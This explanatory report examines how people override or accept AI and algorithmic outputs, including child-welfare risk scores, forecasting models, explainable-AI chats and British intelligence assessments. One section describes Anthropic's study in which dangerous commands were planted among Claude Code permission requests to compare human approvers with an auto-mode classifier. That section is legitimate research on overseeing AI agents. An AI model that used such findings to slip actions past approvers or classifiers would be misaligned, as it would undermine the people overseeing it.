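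Workers were less successful at rejecting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of all families with a high-risk notice and 57 per cent of those given the notice by mistake. They overrode mistaken notices more often than high-risk notices overall, even though an override required a supervisor's approval. For lower scores, there was no clear sign that workers noticed overestimates.

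De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could read the family's records for themselves and had learned to do so before the tool existed. Staff hired since then may have less practice at this. The study shows that workers can often tell when a score is based on misprocessed records. But the "correct" score was still the model's prediction, so the study does not show that workers can tell when the records were processed correctly and the prediction about the family is wrong.

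### The tool alone and the tool with people

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares workers' actual decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of following the score by investigating every child who scored 15 or more. Under that policy, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, compared with 9 points higher under the workers' decisions.

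The county then supplied corrected data, and the researchers repeated the work in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table gives the new results as percentages of the children in calls where workers had a choice.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
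| Workers, before the tool | 50.5 | 42.7 | 7.8 |
| The tool alone (imagined) | 67.9 | 50.0 | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2 | 43.1 | 7.1 |

The comparison is not exact, because the imagined policy would have investigated about 59 per cent of these children, while workers investigated about 47 per cent. But a stricter policy of investigating only the children whose scores made an investigation the default would still have produced a wider gap than the workers did. It would have reached 32.5 per cent of Black children and 20.8 per cent of white children, a gap of 11.7 percentage points.

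The first row of the table shows that the gap was almost the same before the county introduced the tool, so the workers mostly kept the tool from widening it.

After the data were corrected, the tool no longer appeared more accurate than the workers. The researchers counted a decision to investigate as right if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as right if neither happened. The tool alone was right more often than the workers in the original data, by 51.0 to 46.5 per cent, but the workers were slightly ahead in the corrected data, by 50.4 to 48.4 per cent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate. An investigation can itself lead to foster care, so the decision can affect the outcome used to judge it, as treatment did in the pneumonia records.

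### Why workers disagreed with the score

In July 2021 Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. Nine of the 13 thought that the tool scored families too high if they had a long history with public services and too low if they did not. One screener pointed out that the county has no records of the therapy people get through private insurance. Black families in the county have more contact with public services on average, so a worker who discounts that history will reject more high scores for Black families even without considering race. A supervisor said that narrowing the racial gap was "not the intention, just the outcome".

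Other disagreements concerned facts that the score leaves out. Screeners complained that it did not properly account for the allegation. In one case the tool gave a family the maximum score of 20, but the screener saw no point in an investigation because the child was already in custody. In another, a mother of four had a middling score of 11, but the screener recommended an investigation because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, missed school and dental problems. One or two of these would not have been enough. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the researchers' account for general readers, describes a worker who dismissed a prison sentence from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the family's present situation.

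Five screeners did think about race, as a reason to doubt the information they received. One described a white teenager who needed nine root canals but whose dentist had never reported the family. Another called the tool "very biased, but so is the world".

The county disputes part of this, stating in its FAQ that for 45 per cent of families, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score than similar families had. A supervisor replied that other records, such as those of public mental-health care, could still raise poorer families' scores. The interviews took place about three years after the decisions in the data, and the researchers showed workers the racial gaps before asking about them. Some of the reasons workers gave may therefore be explanations they came up with afterwards.

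### Did the tool change the racial gap?

County officials called research that examined the tool alone "hypothetical" because workers can always override the score, according to WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. That objection is fair if the question is what the tool has done in practice. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced, using 79,725 calls from 2010 to 2019.

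Before the tool, calls involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely than calls involving white children to lead to an investigation. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller. It shrank most among calls with scores of 18 to 20, by 6.0 points, or 65 per cent. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute the change to the high-risk default, which seems to have added proportionally more high-risk white families to the investigations. The racial gap also varied less from one screener to another.

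This is compatible with the finding that workers narrowed the racial gap that the tool alone would have produced. Because of the default, they investigated some high-scoring white families they would previously have passed over. They also overrode the tool for some Black families whose scores would otherwise have sent them for investigation.

The evidence for the tool's effect has weaknesses. The overall gap fell sharply in the year of the launch and later widened again, though the improvement lasted among high-risk calls. Anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. The researchers addressed this for removals by using abuse allegations, which the score cannot affect, as a comparison. They estimated that the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, about half, but the estimate was significant only at the looser 10 per cent level. Putnam-Hornstein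 and Vaithianathan also built the tool for the county and have interests in a company that does such work.

To check whether workers had narrowed the gap by making worse decisions, Rittenhouse and colleagues also counted two kinds of error as shares of all calls. They counted a case as missed if staff did not investigate and a child entered foster care within six months, and an investigation as unneeded if no child entered foster care in that time.

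| Share of calls (%) | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 1.50 | 1.17 | 3.02 | 2.70 |
| Unneeded investigations | 37.0 | 35.6 | 42.8 | 41.2 |

Missed cases and unneeded investigations both became less common for Black and white children, but missed cases fell by 22 per cent for white children and only 11 per cent for Black children. However, unneeded investigations rose among calls with the highest scores, where the default applies. Some of those families may have received help at home that made removal unnecessary, so "unneeded" may be too harsh.

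### When overrides add to unfairness

In Kentucky, judges' overrides of a risk score widened the racial gap in decisions about bail, the money a defendant must pay to stay out of jail before trial. Cheng and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Alex Albright, which found that after judges began receiving the scores, the racial gap in their decisions was wider than in either their earlier decisions or the score's recommendations. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, this happened because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and because judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was Black.

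Albright compared periods before and after a change in the law, but Imai, Jiang and colleagues ran a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge received risk scores for only some arrested people. They reported in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (2023) that the scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on racial differences in them, though they may have widened an existing difference between men and women.

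*Better Together?* (2025), by Grimon and Mills, reports a more encouraging result from a randomised experiment in child protection. Giving workers a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. As Rittenhouse and colleagues note, access to the score also reduced hospital stays for children's injuries, but only 4 per cent of the children involved with the agency were Black, and the scores came without a default decision.

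Overrides can make decisions more or less fair. In Allegheny County, workers discounted records that they believed overstated the risk in Black families. In Kentucky, judges were harsher than the score-based recommendation more often when the defendant was Black. To find out whether overrides are making its decisions fairer, an agency has to record the score and the decision for every case and compare the overrides by group.

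### Why fairness measures collide

Research on race in Allegheny County mainly compares how often staff investigate reports about Black and white children. Demographic parity requires the two rates to be equal, which would be right if the reported children in both groups were equally at risk. If they are not, equal rates would mean investigating too many families in one group or too few in the other. Researchers therefore also compare errors, which raises a mathematical problem.

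It became widely known through a dispute about courts. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, alleged that software for predicting who would commit further crimes was biased against Black people. Its defenders replied that a high score meant the same chance of reoffending for both races. The following year Alexandra Chouldechova, who later worked on the study of Allegheny's faulty scores, published a relation showing that both sides could be right about the numbers:

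false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here *p* is the base rate, the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are correct. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of true cases that the tool misses. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags.

The formula follows from counting flags. In a group of *N* people, the tool correctly flags *Np*(1 − FNR). For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the *N*(1 − *p*) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate.

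Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups, but the base rates are 30 and 50 per cent.

| Per 1,000 families | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 300 | 500 |
| True cases flagged | 180 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 120 | 200 |
| Families without the outcome | 700 | 500 |
| False positive rate | 17% | 40% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of true cases in each. But a family in group B that has done nothing wrong is more than twice as likely to be flagged as one in group A. The tool also flags 300 families in group A and 500 in group B, so it fails demographic parity.

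The developers could lower group B's false positive rate to 17 per cent, but only by changing the share of flags that are correct (the PPV) or the share of true cases the tool misses. If they kept the PPV at 60 per cent, the tool would miss about 74 per cent of true cases in group B, up from 40. If they kept the misses at 40 per cent, the PPV in group B would have to rise to 78 per cent, so a flag would imply a different probability of a true case in each group. The conflict would disappear only if the tool made no errors or the groups had equal base rates.

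The choice of fairness measure depends on whose interests come first. A screener acting on a score of 18 needs it to indicate the same risk for every family. An innocent family cares about its chance of being investigated, which is the false positive rate, and a child in danger depends on the tool not missing the case.

The formula also assumes that the measured base rate is accurate, which is doubtful in Allegheny County. Nobody observes neglect directly, and the tool's records show which children an agency removed. If earlier officials removed Black children too readily, the measured base rate for Black children is too high. A tool could then look fair by every measure in the table while repeating the officials' bias. In its audit, the ACLU declined to judge whether the tool was fair, partly for this reason and partly because the tool's scores now influence the removals that researchers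 use to check it.

### Design choices and the county's defence

The ACLU mainly argues that choices the developers treated as technical were policy decisions. The audit gives the example of a family with three children who score 5, 10 and 18. The report concerns the child who scores 5, but the household gets the high-risk notice because of the oldest child's score. When the ACLU applied the household rule to the county's data, 33 per cent of Black households and 20 per cent of other households were classed as high-risk.

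Its second criticism is that the tool uses criminal and mental-health records, which hold more information about communities that the authorities already watch closely. The third is that many inputs describe a family's past, so parents have no way to improve their score. The developers had called one threshold for choosing inputs "rather arbitrary". The ACLU asked the county for comment twice in early 2023 and had received none when it published.

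Erin Dalton, a senior county official, defended the tool to reporters, saying that nobody should have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information". The county's page also cites an independent ethical review, which found the tool appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than earlier methods. The accuracy results are sensitive to how researchers prepare the data, however, which weakens that defence. The impact evaluation that the county commissioned also had mixed results. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of it, the tool made decisions to investigate more accurate but may have made decisions not to investigate slightly less accurate. They also report that it reduced the racial gap in investigations but possibly widened the racial gap in accuracy.

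### Workers who accept the score, and families who receive it

In interviews, workers described setting aside scores that they thought penalised poor families, which is consistent with the idea that perceived unfairness lowers acceptance. But the same workers also rejected scores because they didn't take the allegation into account, which is unrelated to fairness between groups. None of these studies varied how fair the tool seemed and then counted how often workers followed it, so the size of any effect is unknown.

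The clearest evidence about workers' motives suggests that usefulness matters more to them than fairness. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed word-for-word transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said it gave too much weight to the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision. Wildeman found no principled resistance to using algorithms.

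Concerns about fairness have had a more visible effect on agencies. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that Oregon stopped using a similar tool after people raised concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families, and that California abandoned plans for one partly over racial equity.

Parents cannot decline to be scored, and may never learn that they were. ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* describes how bewildered one family, the Hackneys, were to hear that a machine had labelled them high-risk. Their lawyer filed a complaint with the US Justice Department alleging discrimination against disabled people, and filed or assisted with similar complaints for two other families in the county. Fortune (2023) carried an Associated Press report that January that the department was scrutinising the tool over such concerns. Most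 of the statistical work compares Black and white children, so it doesn't show whether the tool discriminates against disabled people.

Workers' acceptance is therefore a poor guide to what families think. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of affected communities, which found that whether people saw the use of such tools as just depended on their general distrust of the child-welfare system and on whether and how caseworkers and families learned about the risk information. A county can change what it tells parents about a score, but making the score more accurate would not remove their distrust of the system.

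## Interactivity: people who may change or question the AI's answer

Call screeners in Allegheny County could override a risk score they disagreed with. Other systems let people adjust a forecast, ask a chatbot to explain its answer, or stop a program before it deletes a file. People more readily accept an AI's output, often including its mistakes, when they have some say over it.

### Forecasters who watched a model make mistakes

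Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked volunteers to act as university admissions officers. They used a few facts about each applicant, such as test scores and interview quality, to predict how real business students had ranked among their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Before the main task, some volunteers, chosen at random, made 15 predictions and learned how far off they were. Others saw the model's results, both their own and the model's, or neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students.

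Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model and $1.38 by betting on themselves. Most people who had never seen the model perform chose it, but those who had seen its results were much less likely to. Dietvorst and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Average confidence in the model was 3.04 out of 5 among people who had seen no results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People who had seen only their own results, which were worse than the model's, were not much less confident in themselves than people who had seen no results (2.47 against 2.70), and the difference could be due to chance.

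The same thing happened when people ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, even though their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. It also happened when people chose between the model and a stranger's predictions, so pride cannot fully explain it. Of the 741 people in the five experiments who saw both sets of results, 610 saw the model do better, but even they were generally less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform.

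Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. In one of the airline experiments, people who had seen no results expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it placed about six. They also expected to place 17 themselves, but people managed about two, so disappointment should have turned them against their own judgement as well.

Logg, Minson and Moore found the opposite preference, which they call algorithm appreciation. In their experiments, people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The tasks included forecasting the popularity of songs and judging romantic attraction. Researchers who tried to predict the result expected the reverse.

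These findings conflict less than their names suggest, since people in the 2015 experiments also favoured the model until they saw it make mistakes. The studies offered different choices too. Someone who receives advice can move part of the way towards it, but Dietvorst and colleagues made people commit to one source for every prediction. Hurricane forecasters saw DeepMind's model make errors all season and still gave its forecasts weight, perhaps partly because they never had to accept them in full.

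### A few percentiles of freedom

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. Participants predicted the percentiles of real high-school students on a mathematics test, using nine facts about each student. They learned that a model using the same facts was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most then chose between their own forecasts and the model's for 20 students, with a bonus for accuracy. The researchers randomly varied how much participants could change the model's forecasts if they chose it.

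| Experiment | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Chose the model | Average change by those who chose it (percentiles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (288 people) | None | 32% | 0 |
| 1 | Any change to 10 of the 20 | 73% | 5.3 |
| 1 | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% | 4.7 |
| 2 (816 people) | None | 47% | 0 |
| 2 | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 71% | 5.0 |
| 2 | Up to 5 percentiles on each | 71% | 2.6 |
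| 2 | Up to 2 percentiles on each | 68% | 1.3 |

In both experiments, people who could make changes also ended up with more accurate forecasts, because more of them used the model. They were no better than the others at forecasting on their own.

A third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether this would last once people had seen the model's errors. In a first round of ten forecasts, half the participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter could adjust each one by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter could adjust them freely. After learning how they had done, they chose a method for a second round. More than 80 per cent of each group chose to use the model in some way. Those who had been able to make changes were more likely to accept its forecasts unchanged (30 per cent, against 12 per cent of those who had not). However, those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged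 made none of their own in the first round, so they had no chance to discover how poor their own would have been.

### Does adjusting add knowledge?

The results with a 2-percentile limit on changes are the best evidence that people wanted some control more than they wanted to correct the model. Letting people change its forecasts by up to 2 percentiles raised the share choosing the model from 47 to 68 per cent, and a 10-percentile limit raised it by only another three points. Even if someone moved every forecast 2 percentiles in the right direction, the average error would fall only from 17.5 to 15.5 percentiles. The bonus dropped in steps of 5 percentiles, so both errors would have earned the same 20 cents.

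Accuracy in the third experiment supports this reading. In the second round, the average error was 17.9 percentiles for people who made limited adjustments and 18.2 for those who used the model unchanged, a difference that chance could easily produce. The average error was 20.3 for people who adjusted freely and 24.5 for those who used only their own forecasts. People chose among these methods, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. But in the first round, where the researchers assigned the methods, free adjustment was also significantly less accurate than no adjustment.

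Nobody measured a sense of control directly, but people who could make changes reported more satisfaction. People limited to changes of 10 percentiles were about as satisfied as people with no limit. The desire for control may also not be specific to machines. In a supplementary experiment, people preferred another participant's forecasts when they could modify them.

A control that adds no knowledge can still improve decisions if it draws people away from something worse:

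average error = share using the model × error of the forecasts they submit + share not using it × error of people's own forecasts

Combining the choice rates from the first experiment with the errors from the third gives a rough estimate of the gain. With no changes allowed, the average error would be 0.32 × 18.2 + 0.68 × 24.5, or about 22.5 percentiles. With changes of up to 10 percentiles, it would be 0.76 × 17.9 + 0.24 × 24.5, or about 19.5. The gain would disappear only if people's adjustments raised the error of the model's forecasts to nearly 22. An organisation that could require everyone to use the model's forecasts unchanged would have an even lower error, 18.2, but its staff would probably be less satisfied.

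The gain from letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations depends on the alternative being worse than the algorithm. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people chose between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. They chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time, which is further evidence against a general aversion to algorithms. Letting people monitor and adjust the recommendations raised the preference for the algorithm by 7 percentage points but made the decisions less accurate. Choosing the algorithm more often did not offset this loss, because the person's advice was just as good. Participants were less likely to intervene in the least accurate recommendations, where a correction would have helped most.

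Public institutions often recommend human involvement as a safeguard against faulty automated decisions. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, simulated this by asking people to judge defendants with support from a supposed AI. Incorrect support affected the judgements of the people who were meant to catch the errors.

People can overlook gaps in an AI's output even when they are free to rewrite it completely. Colombatto and colleagues let participants change anything in ChatGPT's event plans, warned them that the AI could make mistakes, and offered $10 for the most complete plan, but participants still overlooked gaps.

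Most of these participants had little to add. In the forecasting experiments, they saw the same facts the model used and had no special training. A child-welfare screener who can see that a score rests on faulty records, or a nurse who can see the patient, has information the model lacks. Their adjustments could improve the output, but to find out whether they do, researchers would have to compare the adjusted and original outputs with what later happened.

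### Asking the AI about its advice

A user who cannot change the AI's answer may still be able to question it. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 306 people who decided whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Each person gave an answer, saw the AI's recommendation and could then revise their own answer. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time.

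One group received only the recommendation. A second group also had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including the facts that mattered most and the smallest change to the application that would reverse the recommendation. A third group got the same explanations through a chat with ready-made questions. A fourth group used the same chat, but it also directed them to the three facts they had named as most important to their own decision. The researchers later added a fifth group, whose members could type any question to an assistant built on GPT-4, now an old model.

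As before, relative AI-reliance is how often people switched when they had disagreed with the AI and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they had disagreed and the AI was wrong. The table gives averages across people.

| | Advice only | Dashboard | Chat with set questions | Chat about the user's reasons | Chat with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
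| Final answers matching the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Relative AI-reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Correct final answers | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Time for the whole study (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

Every form of explanation made people much worse at resisting wrong advice. Only the chat with set questions clearly made them better at accepting right advice. The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, and every group did worse than the AI alone. People who chatted with GPT-4 took almost three times as long as those who saw only the advice, with about the same accuracy.

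The effects on understanding and trust were weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says people understood the AI better with the chat than with the dashboard, but the tests found no significant difference in how well people felt they understood it. The researchers also checked understanding by comparing the three facts each person named as most important with the model's own ranking. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse on this than the other groups with explanations. On trust, people who had the dashboard or either of the simpler chats found the AI more understandable and predictable than people who had only the advice, but they did not rate it as significantly more reliable or trust it significantly more in general.

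He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. In their data, people who felt they understood the AI also tended to over-rely on it, but that doesn't show which came first. The procedure may also have contributed, because people in the chat groups had to view at least two explanations for each applicant before continuing, and most explanations addressed why the AI had reached its answer rather than whether it was right.

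GPT-4's fluency could have made weak reasons more convincing. Free-form conversation also lets people ask leading questions, which is especially dangerous for intelligence analysts.

### Making people think first

An older idea is to slow people down. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested "cognitive forcing" designs, such as asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, or making them wait for the AI's advice. These designs reduced over-reliance, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

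He and colleagues' results show that answering before seeing the AI's advice is not enough to keep people from following it when it is wrong. Everyone in their experiment answered first, but those who then received explanations still abandoned most of their correct answers when the AI disagreed. No group saw the advice immediately, so the experiment cannot show how much worse people would have done without answering first. The chat about people's own reasons, also meant to make them think, did not significantly improve trust or reliance compared with the ordinary chat.

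*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) reports a more favourable result for explanations that people can manipulate. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students sorted computer-security alerts into real threats, harmless anomalies and false alarms. Each person sorted four alerts with each of four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation of the AI's recommendation | Correct | Seconds per alert | Reported workload (0–100) |
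|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence display | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 |
| Written reasons | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 |
| "What if" statements, some with sliders | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 |
| Confidence display with optional reasons | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 |

People read the written reasons fastest, and novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. The "what if" statements showed users how the recommendation would change if, for example, an internet address were not on a list of known threats. They improved accuracy but took more time and effort.

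The sliders may not be the reason for the better results, since the confidence display with optional reasons did at least as well. Both of the better designs required users to do something to see more. The experiment was small, had no group without explanations and did not report accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations. It therefore can't show whether people resisted the AI's mistakes or simply followed it more often.

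An extra five seconds per alert is easy to accept in an experiment with 16 alerts, but an analyst with hundreds to clear in a shift might skip the optional reasons. A hospital might not tolerate a compulsory delay in an emergency.

### Approving what an agent does

When an AI agent proposes an action, such as running code or sending a message, accepting its output means letting it act. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, originally required users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on automatic approval or interrupt the agent while it worked.

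Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people with 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent among people with about ten sessions.

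Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, since someone who approves every command has less reason to interrupt. But experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings pushed beginners towards approving each step. People who dislike an agent may also give up before 750 sessions, which would leave the more trusting users in the experienced group.

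Users also interrupted the agent for many reasons. By Claude's own classification, 32 per cent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. An interruption rate therefore does not measure how often people caught an error or how many errors they missed.

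Approval rates are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. If nearly all the commands were safe, approving nearly all of them was correct. Users did, however, reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans. A plan sets out a whole approach, so it gives a programmer more to disagree with than a single command, which may be one of hundreds that day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the effect of so many requests "approval fatigue", which resembles the alert fatigue of nurses who receive too many sepsis warnings.

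To test people's judgement, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, in which a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous (a classifier) replaces most requests for approval.

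| Dangerous commands | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89 per cent. People blocked about 17 per cent early in a session but about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. If both had reviewed every command, the testers would have blocked only six in addition to the 937 that auto mode blocked.

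This is much better evidence about judgement than an approval rate, because people should have refused every planted command. However, the testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than programmers with something to lose. Anthropic also published the figures to support making auto mode the default, which it did for most individual and team plans in August 2026. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

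The comparison leaves out safe commands. A classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones, but it would have been useless. Anthropic reports that programmers using auto mode at its business customers completed about 25 per cent more code changes. That makes it unlikely that the classifier blocks everything, but it doesn't show how often the classifier blocks safe commands.

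### Testing whether a control helps

Researchers can assess a control by giving it to a random half of users and comparing how often each half accepts right outputs and wrong ones.

He and colleagues' figures show why both kinds of output matter. Suppose the AI is right in a share *x* of the cases where it and the person initially disagree. The person's final accuracy in those cases is then

accuracy = *x* × relative AI-reliance + (1 − *x*) × relative self-reliance

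If the AI is right in a share *x* of disagreements, people given only its advice decide correctly in 0.35*x* + 0.57(1 − *x*) of them. People who can also ask set questions in a chat decide correctly in 0.60*x* + 0.23(1 − *x*). The chat therefore improves decisions only if the AI is right in more than about 58 per cent of disagreements. The threshold is about 65 per cent for the dashboard and 78 per cent for the chat with GPT-4. These figures are approximate because each person saw only three wrong recommendations, but they suggest that the same chat could help people who use a strong AI and harm people who use a weak one.

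For numerical forecasts, researchers can compare the error before and after each adjustment, and measure the share of people who use the model at all. Agents are harder to test because stopping one changes what happens next. Researchers could run copies of the same task with and without the interruption and have engineers judge the results. For approvals, Anthropic planted dangerous commands. Researchers could add harmless commands that look alarming and count how many of each kind people refuse.

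## Accessibility: British officials given AI-derived intelligence

Unlike programmers, who can question an AI agent or stop it, ministers who read an intelligence assessment usually don't see the AI that contributed to it. Before the assessment reaches them, an analyst has weighed the AI's output against other sources and written a few pages on what it all probably means. The analyst's writing therefore mostly determines how accessible the AI's findings are to a minister without technical training.

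In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), Hughes, Carter and colleagues examined how British officials respond to AI-derived intelligence. They did the study for a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Two government bodies commissioned it: GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes national security assessments for ministers and senior officials.

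British analysts follow eight standards, much like the nine in the American Directive 203. Both sets stem from the intelligence on Iraq. In 2004 a review by Lord Butler found that several key judgements before the war did not reflect the limits of the intelligence behind them. The government responded by creating the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose team sets standards and trains analysts. PHIA (2025) requires assessments to be independent, clear, comprehensive, auditable, relevant, rigorous, objective and timely.

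AI can help analysts meet one of these standards while making others harder to meet. Hughes and colleagues argue that analysts who refuse to use a proven AI tool may miss patterns in the data, so their work would not be comprehensive. But analysts who rely on an opaque model may be unable to give a clear, auditable account of how it reached its result. Checking the result by hand can take up all the time the model saved.

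### Sixteen officials and an invented classifier

Between June 2023 and January 2024, Hughes and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials from across government received assessments about a threat to an election's security and discussed what to do. The assessments drew on results from a fictional classifier.

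The officials scrutinised the AI-derived findings much more than they usually would other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with a model nobody could interpret, and they wanted other, interpretable sources to confirm its results. They generally trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They saw its output as a good reason to start an investigation, but not enough on its own to justify high-stakes action.

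The distinction between events and causes is sensible. If a classifier reports that tanks have moved, an analyst can look for them in a satellite photograph, but the photograph won't show why a government moved them or whether a warning would make it pull them back. Like the pneumonia model, a classifier may have learned only which events tend to occur together. Dstl's *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), guidance from the British defence laboratory, makes a similar distinction between puzzles, which have answers that analysts can check, and mysteries, such as a country's foreign policy in ten years' time.

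Every official wanted strong assurance about the model, but only a minority asked for technical details, such as how its developers had trained and tested it. Perhaps the others wanted someone they trusted to vouch for the model. One participant asked for "authoritative statements" on the strengths and limits of particular models, and the officials considered it essential to have a technical expert in the room. But some may have stayed quiet because they didn't know what to ask. Officials with technical expertise led the conversation, which left others out of parts of it. One said they knew "so little about AI" that they did not feel confident enough to decide. The number of requests for detail is therefore weak evidence of how much detail officials need.

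The exercise was also small, and its 16 officials talked together, so their opinions were not independent. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. The officials had no real election to protect, and the classifier was invented, so it had no track record. Hurricane forecasters gave weight to a model they couldn't interpret because they had seen its results, and officials might do the same with a system they had used for years.

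A stronger test would give half the officials the same assessment with the AI's findings attributed to a conventional source. Without that comparison, the exercise cannot show how much of the scrutiny was due to the mention of AI rather than to the use of any unfamiliar source. It also cannot show whether the officials relied on the AI too little, because the threat was invented and there is no outcome to compare with their decisions. Attitudes may also have changed since January 2024. Hughes and colleagues expected officials to want less assurance as AI became part of daily life.

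### How an error rate becomes a word

Developers can describe a classifier's weaknesses in detail, but a minister has time for only a sentence or two. Hughes and colleagues propose reducing the detail in stages. Analysts would receive the error rates at different settings and information about where the model and its training data came from. They would reduce these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, then combine those into one rating of "statistical confidence" to help them choose the standard terms that British assessments already use.

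PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives seven terms for how likely a statement is to be true.

| Term | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

Analysts also rate their confidence in the basis for the judgement as high, moderate or low. This rating reflects the information they had, how rigorously they analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. A short statement explains what uncertainty remains and where it comes from.

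An invented example shows what information can be lost before the intelligence reaches officials. Suppose a classifier examines networks of social media accounts and flags those that a foreign state seems to run. Shortly before an election, it flags a network that is spreading false information about polling stations. The developers had tested it on 500 state-run networks and 500 others from earlier elections. It flagged 400 of the state-run networks and 100 of the others, so 80 per cent of its flags were correct. At a stricter setting, it flagged 200 state-run networks and 10 others, so 95 per cent of its flags were correct. Results were similar across elections.

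| Stage | What the reader sees | What has disappeared |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' test report | Missed networks and false alarms at both settings; the make-up of the test | Nothing yet |
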